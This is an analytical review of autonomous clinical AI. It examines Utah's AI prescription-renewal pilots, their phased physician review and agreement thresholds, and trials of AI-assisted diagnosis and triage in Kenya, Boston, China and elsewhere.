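All of these remedies assume that a human check is worth having. Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla dispute this in an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, a doctor who corrects the AI will probably make care worse.

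If the AI is right more often than the reviewer, the reviewer is usually the one who is wrong when they disagree. Unless reviewers can tell which disagreements are the exceptions, they will overrule more correct decisions than incorrect ones. This is the reverse of automation bias, in which reviewers accept the AI's wrong answers, and the same doctor can make both errors.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the essay's evidence. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The essay also cites research showing that people, especially experts, tend to override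 algorithms even when told that the algorithm is more accurate.

Several of the studies above fit this pattern. Vedadi's reviewers worsened the agent's diagnoses more often than they improved them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier randomised trial, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly help physicians, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than they did. The gap was smaller in Everett's study, where the AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), not significantly higher than the clinicians who used it.

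Chanda's published counts allow a more exact comparison, because they show how often the doctor and the AI were each right across the same 736 decisions:

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctor after seeing the AI's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| AI alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Someone who always picks the right one of the two | 692 | 94.0% |

The doctors' final answers were worse than the AI's, as the essay would predict, although the doctors had started with 48 correct answers that the AI had missed. A reviewer who kept those 48 and otherwise accepted the AI's answers would have beaten the AI comfortably, but the doctors could not reliably tell which ones to keep.

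The essay has weaknesses, some of which its authors admit. Most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) says the same of the wider research comparing doctors with AI. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that better scores on tasks such as diagnosis do not necessarily mean healthier patients. He cites a Kenyan trial in which AI support improved doctors' documentation but did not lower the rate of treatment failure. Two of the essay's four authors also have a financial stake in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

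The American Medical Association's reply is less persuasive. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" and that medicine is an art. That may be true, but it does not address the claim that having physicians in the loop lowers accuracy.

Most of these experiments gave the doctor and the AI the same case to read, so the doctor could contribute only judgement, which the models are now good at. But the agent handling the woman's request for more apixaban could be a better diagnostician than any doctor in Utah and still renew the drug, because nobody has told it about her ulcer. A doctor who has read about the ulcer in her discharge letter could stop the renewal without being cleverer than the agent.

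The essay is therefore a good argument against paying doctors to reread the summary the agent used, but a much weaker one against giving them the hospital record. A clinic might let reviewers stop a decision whenever they find a fact the agent lacked, but require a second opinion before they overrule the agent on judgement alone.

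## Utah's prescription pilots and the staged removal of review

Utah lets companies reduce physician review of their clinical agents in steps, based mainly on how often physicians have agreed with the agent so far. The first and best-documented case is Doctronic, whose agent renews prescriptions for $4 each.

Doctronic works under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary, supervised waiver of named rules for one AI product. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the profession must sign as well as the Office. In this case, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. All three parties signed the Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, although "draft" remains in its title. It runs for 12 months, and the Office or Doctronic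 can end it at any time. Deseret News (2026) reports that the service went live in December, some weeks before the state announced it on January 6.

### The route of a renewal

Suppose the woman who takes apixaban, and who had a bleeding ulcer three weeks ago, asks Doctronic for more tablets. The agreement sets out these steps:

1. She creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
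2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is hers.
3. Doctronic searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing data, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.
4. The agent asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent laboratory tests and new medical events.
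5. The agent applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case.
6. An approved renewal, for 30, 60 or 90 days, goes to her pharmacy with a label identifying it as the work of an AI.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send any renewal back to one of Doctronic's physicians. But if the software cannot read a patient's label, the patient gets an email address for technical support and no clinician is notified.

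The agent is most likely to find the bleed in step 4, when it has to ask about new medical events. If she doesn't mention the hospital stay, the pharmacy data in step 3 may still contain a clue. Doctors usually prescribe an acid-suppressing drug after a bleeding ulcer, so the data would probably show that she started one three weeks ago. An alert physician might ask why, but the agreement requires the agent to check her other medicines for harmful interactions, and an acid suppressant taken with apixaban would not normally be flagged as one.

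### What the state agreed not to enforce

For renewals that follow these steps, the Division of Professional Licensing made four main concessions:

- The agent may authorise renewals although it has no licence to practise.
- Several duties of telehealth providers, such as taking a proper history, count as fulfilled if the agent follows the agreed steps.
- Doctronic does not have to create a medical record and make it available to the patient, as telehealth providers normally must.
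- The Division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the agent's renewals, provided the clinician had no direct dealings with the patient.

Other federal, state and local laws still apply, including privacy law, and patients keep their right to sue. The agent may renew only medicines on a list of about 190, and it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Before discussing the renewal, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI and how they can complain to the state. It must also send the state monthly figures on accepted and denied requests, physicians' agreement with those decisions, complaints, and any harm it learns of.

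The concession about named prescribers matters most for accountability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures patients that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the agreement, because once prior review ends, the named physician may never have looked at the case, and the licensing authority has promised not to pursue the physician for that alone.

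### 250 of what?

The agreement has three phases. In phase 1, physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before anything reaches a pharmacy. In phase 2, they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only after any prescription has reached the pharmacy. In phase 3, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

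Each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions. The pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but the Office changed the rule, according to the state's list of frequently asked questions. Under the signed agreement, the 250 refers to patients overall. Legal Reader's *Utah Pilot Lets AI Renew Prescriptions*, an early account, already described physicians reviewing the first renewals for each type of medication, and Nonalgorithmic reported in November 2026 that the 250 applied to each group of medicines.

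The change is an improvement because, under the original rule, the agent could have started renewing blood thinners without prior review after 250 patients, even if most of them wanted blood pressure tablets. The list of medicines has nine classes, one of which contains apixaban and four other drugs that reduce clotting. If the Office's groups are the same as these classes, the agent must complete 250 prescriptions in that class before it can renew those drugs without prior review, although most of the 250 could still be for aspirin.

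Doctronic seems to still be in phase 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported about seven months after the launch that physicians were still reviewing every case, and in October the Office still described the move to phase 2 as needing its approval. The original 12 months ended that month. The Office can grant an extension and presumably did, since Nonalgorithmic described the service as open to patients in November.

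The plan for phase 2 is less clear. Fierce Healthcare writes that the company will sample 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them.

The agreement also sets no performance threshold at which Doctronic may advance or must stop. It only lists benchmarks, including the share of requests the agent approves and the share of its decisions that physicians agree with.

### The study behind the application

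To support its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters. Both company founders are among the study's authors. The agent's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of encounters, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses judged the agent superior in 36.1% of them. Doctronic's application does not separate the rest into cases where the clinician did better and cases where neither did.

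The 99.2% agreement on treatment plans is less impressive than it looks, because the plans differed in only four encounters even though the top diagnosis differed in about 95. Either most of the competing diagnoses called for the same treatment or the comparison was lenient.

More importantly, the study did not test renewals. Renewal patients come because their tablets are running out, so the agent has to find out whether they have a new problem, while urgent-care patients come to describe one. The most important error in the pilot is renewing a drug that should be stopped, and a comparison of urgent-care diagnoses cannot measure how often the agent does that. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* notes that an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* found meaningful guardrails in Doctronic's pilot but limited evidence from before deployment.

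### Nine months of results

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself rated the risk in each case where a clinician disagreed with its agent, and it rated none of the cases it reported above "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, which the Office thought were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

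The state released fuller data after five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the results as percentages, which come to the following numbers for every 1,000 cases:

| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, but a second accepted the renewal | 43 |
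| Renew | Neither accepted it on the information gathered | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and with about 85% of all the agent's decisions. The 97% that Doctronic cites is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians accepted.

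According to Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic asked for a second opinion when the first physician had doubts. A second opinion used this way can only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first ones accepted, and had doubts about 9% of them, both physicians would have accepted only 596 of the 720 recommended renewals, or 83%. The 97% is a fair measure of how often at least one physician would have signed, but a poor estimate of how often the agent is right.

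The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that the reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. If physicians differ this much among themselves, some of the 9% reflects their habits rather than the agent's mistakes. But they were all judging information that the agent had gathered. TechTarget reports that physicians who hesitated wanted items such as confirmatory laboratory results, so their main complaint was about missing information.

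The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures from the state, and the radio station KUER published them on October 22. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. This is hard to reconcile with the agent recommending renewal in 72% of cases. The completion rate may be lower because the 2,317 requests include those from people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that was not on the list.

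At that volume the pilot will advance slowly. If the 600 prescriptions are the ones that count towards the threshold, at most two medication groups can have reached 250.

Physicians flagged 13 of the reviewed renewals for safety concerns, and in each case both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If they reviewed 600, that is 2.2%, which is consistent with a true rate between about 1.2% and 3.7%. In phase 1, a physician sees such a renewal before the pharmacy does. In phase 3, a random 5% sample would miss all 13 about half the time, and a 10% sample about a quarter of the time.

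Doctronic reports no adverse events, but this is weak evidence about the agent because physicians were checking its work. Even for the agent and physicians together, no events in 600 renewals is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 200. Doctronic also has to report only the harm it knows about. A patient who bleeds will go to an emergency department, where staff may not know that an AI renewed the prescription.

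### What it takes to pass

Utah's second agreement, with Legion Health, does set thresholds for physician agreement. Its agent renews maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, but may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says physicians must agree with more than 98% of the agent's decisions on the first 250 requests, which they review beforehand, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

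Four disagreements in 250 is 1.6%, but a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 4% could plausibly produce that result. The table shows how likely an agent is to pass each stage if every case carries the same chance of a disagreement:

| True disagreement rate | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost never |
| 4% | 3% | Almost never |

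The first stage rejects very poor agents but often passes one with 2% of its renewals disputed, which is above the acceptable rate. The second stage would almost certainly catch that agent, but only after pharmacies had received about 20 disputed renewals that nobody had checked first. A hospital copying this design could review more than 250 cases in advance, though this would take more physician time.

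Doctronic's agent would have failed Legion's first test, which requires 98% agreement. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, and even the generous figure of 97% falls short. The drugs and reviewers differ, so the comparison does not show that Legion's agent is better. If careful physicians agree with each other only about nine times in ten, even an excellent agent will struggle to get 98% agreement from them. It would pass more easily with very routine cases, or with reviewers who accept many wrong answers, as the physicians in the automation bias studies did.

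An agreement rate also applies only to the version of the software that physicians reviewed. Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since reviewers found nearly a third of its escalations overly cautious. Fewer needless escalations would help patients, but the earlier rate would no longer apply to the retuned agent. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, similarly warns that once an organisation has adopted a system, the vendor may change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again.

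### Sampling after release

Phase 3 of Doctronic's agreement relies on monthly samples. Fewer than 600 renewals were completed in nine months, or about 65 a month, so a 5–10% sample would contain three to seven renewals.

If physicians review five renewals a month and a certain error occurs in 2% of renewals, the chance that a month's sample includes the error is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Over a year, the chance is about 70%. To have a 95% chance of including the error, physicians would need to review 149 renewals, which would take two and a half years. An error that affects one renewal in 1,000 would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing in a given month's sample.

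Reviewing a percentage of renewals works much better for a large service. With 10,000 renewals a month, a 5–10% sample would contain 10 to 20 cases of the error that affects 2% of renewals. A small pilot needs a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage, and it would make sense to review all renewals of drugs such as apixaban for much longer.

### Agreement and what happens to the patient

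All these calculations treat a disagreement as an error and an agreement as a success. If the summary of the apixaban request omits the woman's earlier bleed and a physician relies on it to approve the request, this counts as an agreement. The agreement rate stays the same even if she bleeds again a week later. The rate can also fall because a cautious physician wants a blood test that turns out to be normal.

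The rate gives every case equal weight, so a disagreement over an antihistamine counts as much as one over a blood thinner. Doctronic partly corrects for this by rating the risk of each disagreement. But nobody rates the cases on which the agent and the physician agree, so the ratings don't cover mistakes that both make.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, made a similar objection in a letter to the state's medical board, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish that the agent is safe to use independently. The college wants independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the agent misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or works less well for disadvantaged groups. It also warned that the reviewers could be subject to automation bias.

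To measure outcomes, the state would have to follow patients after the renewal, including whether they took the drug and whether they were hospitalized, and compare them with similar people who renewed in the usual way. The Office has scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once it is more confident about safety. This makes some sense, because good results in phase 1 would reflect the physicians' work as well as the agent's. But the state will then decide whether to end prior review before it has much evidence on outcomes. The Office could reduce this problem by following up the phase 1 patients now, for comparison with phase 2.

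### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension in a statement signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

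The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their changes. The department also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and complained in a footnote that such letters should result from public meetings.

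The state's reply answers the claim that patients were in danger in April well, but it answers the board's main objection, to renewals without a physician's assessment, less well. The state's reassurance depends on prior review, and the pilot is meant to test whether that review can end. The board also had reason to feel bypassed, since the agreement called for sharing benchmark results with it.

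*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, by Mello, makes the best case for continuing the pilot. Renewal requests by email create unpaid work for overworked prescribers, and many prescriptions for chronic illness change little over time. Mello concludes that the pilot deserves thoughtful analysis rather than immediate dismissal.

Relations have since improved. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June record a discussion of a joint working group, which now meets regularly with the Office. At the same meeting, a representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards said its guidance covers AI that assists a clinician but not autonomous use. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, said the discussion had begun with how to do this and skipped whether to do it. The Office has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

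### Health records and laboratory results

Critics also objected that the agent could renew drugs without seeing the patient's health record. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three responses:

- **Require it.** Doctronic could renew a prescription only after retrieving the patient's record from another provider or, failing that, after a free video or phone appointment with one of its own clinicians.
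- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend one of these on the first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declined.
- **Leave the agreement as it was.**

The Office recommended encouraging the use of medical records but not requiring it. It argued that a requirement would shut out people who have no regular doctor, that many ordinary renewals happen without a full record, and that the list of medicines already leaves out the drugs for which a record matters most.

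The requirement would exclude fewer people than the first argument implies. Someone with no regular doctor could still take the free appointment, so it would exclude only people who had no retrievable record and declined the appointment. Some patients would decline, perhaps because they came to an online service to avoid appointments, but probably only a minority of those without a regular doctor.

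The Office's third argument, that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, conflicts with the rest of the memorandum. The Office proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file before it renews apixaban, and a recent blood test before it renews chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts. It also gives kidney tests for metformin, which is on the list, as an example of useful laboratory results. Nonalgorithmic adds levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, to these examples.

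So for apixaban, the Office came close to requiring part of the record. How much this would help the woman with the ulcer depends on the test. A blood count taken after her bleed would probably show that she had lost blood, but the kidney test doctors use to check the dose might look normal. Her discharge letter would be more reliable than either test.

The Office then removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. In slides for the medical board, the state said it had improved the requirements for health records. But in August, Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public materials did not show that the system had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes.

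### The October 2026 expansion

*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported on October 5 that the state was adding pilots in which August AI will handle prescription renewals, Expect Fitness will handle physical therapy after childbirth, and Nolla Health will handle acne care. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to Bruce.

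Nolla's agreement goes furthest, because its agent diagnoses a condition and issues a first prescription. The state has kept the task narrow. The agent may treat only mild acne in adults, with creams and gels, and it must refuse or escalate patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding or whose acne is severe. Three of Utah's four prescribing agreements compare as follows:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
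|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 drugs | Renews psychiatric drugs | Diagnoses and treats mild acne |
| Prior review | 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Needed to advance | No number in the signed agreement | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases, and no missed hard stops |
| Retrospective review | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | Weekly |
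| Later monthly sample | 5–10% | Random sample | At least 10% |

Nolla's two physicians review each case independently. This avoids the flaw in Doctronic's 97% figure, where a second opinion could only add approvals. Nolla's lower threshold of 95% is also reasonable, because a wrongly prescribed acne cream rarely does lasting harm and 95% is closer to the rate at which physicians agree with each other.

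A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must always halt the agent. Requiring zero missed hard stops gives extra weight to the worst errors, whereas a simple agreement rate counts all errors equally. But the evidence comes only from patients who had such a condition. If several hundred cases included 20 of these patients and the agent caught them all, it might still miss as many as one in seven in the long run. Nolla could test the agent more thoroughly by adding simulated patients with each condition.

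Escalation is useful only if a clinician responds in time. Legion's agent has to escalate at once if a patient mentions suicide. But TechRepublic reports that urgent reviews are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, which could mean three working days. An alert raised on a Friday evening might then not reach the queue until the following Wednesday, which is too late for a depressed patient who needs urgent help.

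The Office has also tightened its monitoring. In the acne and physical therapy pilots, companies have to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the agent goes back to full physician review. Outside auditors and academic groups will examine the agents' decision logs and test their guardrails. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians have begun checking Doctronic's figures.

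Outside evaluators are clearly better than a company's own physicians, who have an interest in the result. But they receive de-identified logs, so they cannot look up a patient's hospital record. To find a bleed like the one in the apixaban case, the state would have to let someone match renewals with hospital admissions.

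## Results from diagnosis and triage with real patients

Doctronic's agent in Utah repeats a decision that a doctor has already made. Diagnosis and triage are harder for an agent, because it has to work out what is wrong, or how urgent it is, from whatever the patient tells it. Researchers have tested language models on these tasks in working clinics, with thousands of patients, but in nearly every study a clinician either made the decision or saw the patient soon afterwards. The medical AI with the best record of making decisions alone interprets images, such as photographs of the retina.

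### An AI that checks the clinician

The largest study took place at Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda built a tool, AI Consult, into its electronic record. When the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o checks the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician may open, and red signals a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The AI reviews the clinician's work, but the clinician still makes every decision.

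*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave an AI decision support tool to about half of the clinicians at each clinic. Physicians who did not know which visits had involved AI then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Both rates are high, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only fairly well on whether it contained an error. The raters were also reading notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the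 care.

Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since patients whom the raters thought had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

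Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven in the AI group and five in the other, including one death in each group. The AI had produced red alerts in both deaths. One patient, a young adult with chest pain, was in the group without the tool, where the software ran but nobody could see its warnings. The other, an infant with low oxygen levels, was seen early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably on the screen. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the AI's advice caused harm, but three in which it failed to suggest a safer course. One of the three involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

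The alerts did little by themselves. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert whether or not the clinician could see it. The share fell to 20% in the AI group only after Penda fixed delays in the software, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

### The randomised trial that followed

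Penda then took part in a trial with a stricter outcome measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients enrolled at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Family physicians who did not know which group the patient was in judged each possible failure.

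Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). These raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics, because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured AI, with five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range was from 13 fewer to one more, which includes no effect.

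Fewer rated errors may not have clearly improved health for several reasons. About 98% of patients in both groups recovered without a treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures, but not a modest reduction. Clinicians also often did not take the advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe or mostly safe, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in 28%.

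Six patients died during the trial and 27 went into hospital. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but write in the discussion that the trial could not detect rare severe harms and does not establish that the groups were equally safe. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would probably take more than 100,000 patients.

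The model cost about four US cents per patient, and in an unplanned analysis, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with AI. A clinic manager could reasonably adopt the tool on these results, but they are much weaker support for letting the same model treat patients by itself, which neither study tried.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, whose guardrailed version was tested with patient actors as described above, has since interviewed real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from April to November 2025. One hundred adults typed their histories into AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE gave them possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the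 transcript and a summary. The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE.

A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop the conversation if the patient was in danger or badly distressed, if it might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

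No supervisor had to stop a chat. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors said something to the patient on three occasions. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had mistaken a past operation for a future one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. The study had appeared in The Lancet by then, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

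Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. A panel established each final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit:

| AMIE's list of possible diagnoses | Patients |
|---|---|
| Final diagnosis ranked first | 56% |
| Among the first three | 75% |
| Among the first seven | 90% |

Physicians who compared AMIE's treatment plans with the doctors' plans, without knowing which was which, rated them similarly safe and appropriate but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value. The doctors had several advantages, including a physical examination, the health record and AMIE's transcript. However, the final diagnosis in the chart came from a doctor who might have read AMIE's suggestions first, which could make AMIE look more accurate than it was.

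These patients were also fairly easy to keep safe. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer, and participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. AMIE sent nobody to an emergency department, so whether it can recognise an emergency in a real patient remains untested.

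The doctor who saw the patient next was a less dependable safeguard than the supervisor. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. In three-quarters of the other 44, doctors described the material as helpful for preparing, and in one they described it as somewhat harmful.

Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, describe a larger trial in which Google and the telehealth provider Included Health will compare AI with standard practice across the United States. Google has since said that the trial is under way, without giving results.

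### Intake and triage in other services

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before they see a hospital specialist. The trial included 2,069 patients at two hospitals in China. One group used PreA on their own, another used it with help from staff, and the third went straight to the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it. Patients also found communication easier, and specialists thought care was better coordinated.

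A specialist saw every patient in all three groups of the trial. For patients who had used PreA, the specialist first read its report, for an average of 15 seconds. Results were similar with and without staff help, and the paper presents this as confirmation that PreA can operate autonomously, but the staff only helped patients use the software. The researchers measured time and experience and did not follow the patients' health, so the main results would not show whether PreA's report had led a hurried specialist to miss a diagnosis.

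Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina locations. A pilot had cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That could free nurses for the sickest callers, but the share would also fall if the agent failed to pass on some patients who needed a nurse. To check for this, the institute would have to find out what happened to the callers who did not reach a nurse.

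In emergency departments, the AI is usually a tool that advises the triage nurse. Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reports Taylor and colleagues' finding that nurses with such a tool were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and that patients moved through the department faster. These results are useful for assessing nurses assisted by AI, but they don't show how well the AI would perform without a nurse.

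The wider research on triage is mostly about prediction. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies. Four of these predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults, and in those four, a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill had about an 87% chance of having a higher risk score than one who did not. A hospital still has to choose the score at which a patient counts as urgent, and few of the studies reported enough about errors at particular thresholds to guide that choice. Ashour and El-Banna conclude that good predictive results like these do not show that the tools improve patient outcomes or are ready for routine use.

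Symptom checkers come closer to unsupervised triage, because the patient can act on the advice at once. Cotte and colleagues compared what patients intended to do before using one with the care they later sought. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) reports that they found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care. This is encouraging, but a few patients could still be dangerously under-triaged even if care is more appropriate on average.

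Patients' opinions of a medical chatbot are not a reliable substitute for clinicians' checks. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied 802 Americans who used a Google chatbot to prepare for an appointment. Patients' ratings of the chatbot were not significantly correlated with clinicians' ratings, so a patient may feel well prepared by a conversation that a clinician would rate poorly.

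Most other chatbots used with patients have had a clinician available. Brodeur and colleagues describe several arrangements. Alan, a French health insurer, requires a physician to rate each of its chatbot's replies within 15 minutes. The developers of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, monitored every response and contacted patients when one was inappropriate. Hippocratic AI's agents handle only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and hand over to nurses. An earlier triage system from Babylon Health, however, operated autonomously and raised concerns about misdiagnosis and harm.

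*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 350,000 conversations that patients of the American company Grow Therapy had with an AI coach between therapy sessions. The company relied on preventive design, automatic monitoring during the conversation and continuing evaluation by clinicians, rather than having clinicians review every conversation. This is the most conversations in any of these accounts, but the tool coached people who already had a therapist and did not diagnose or triage them.

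### AI that already decides alone

In April 2018, before today's chatbots existed, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, an unsupervised AI system that checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A member of staff photographs both eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, without a clinician having to interpret the photographs.

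In the trial behind that decision, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine in 2018, the software gave a result for 819 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Compared with an expert reading centre that had more detailed images, it detected about 87% of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, missing 25, and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. The researchers could count the missed cases because the reading centre assessed every participant, regardless of the software's result.

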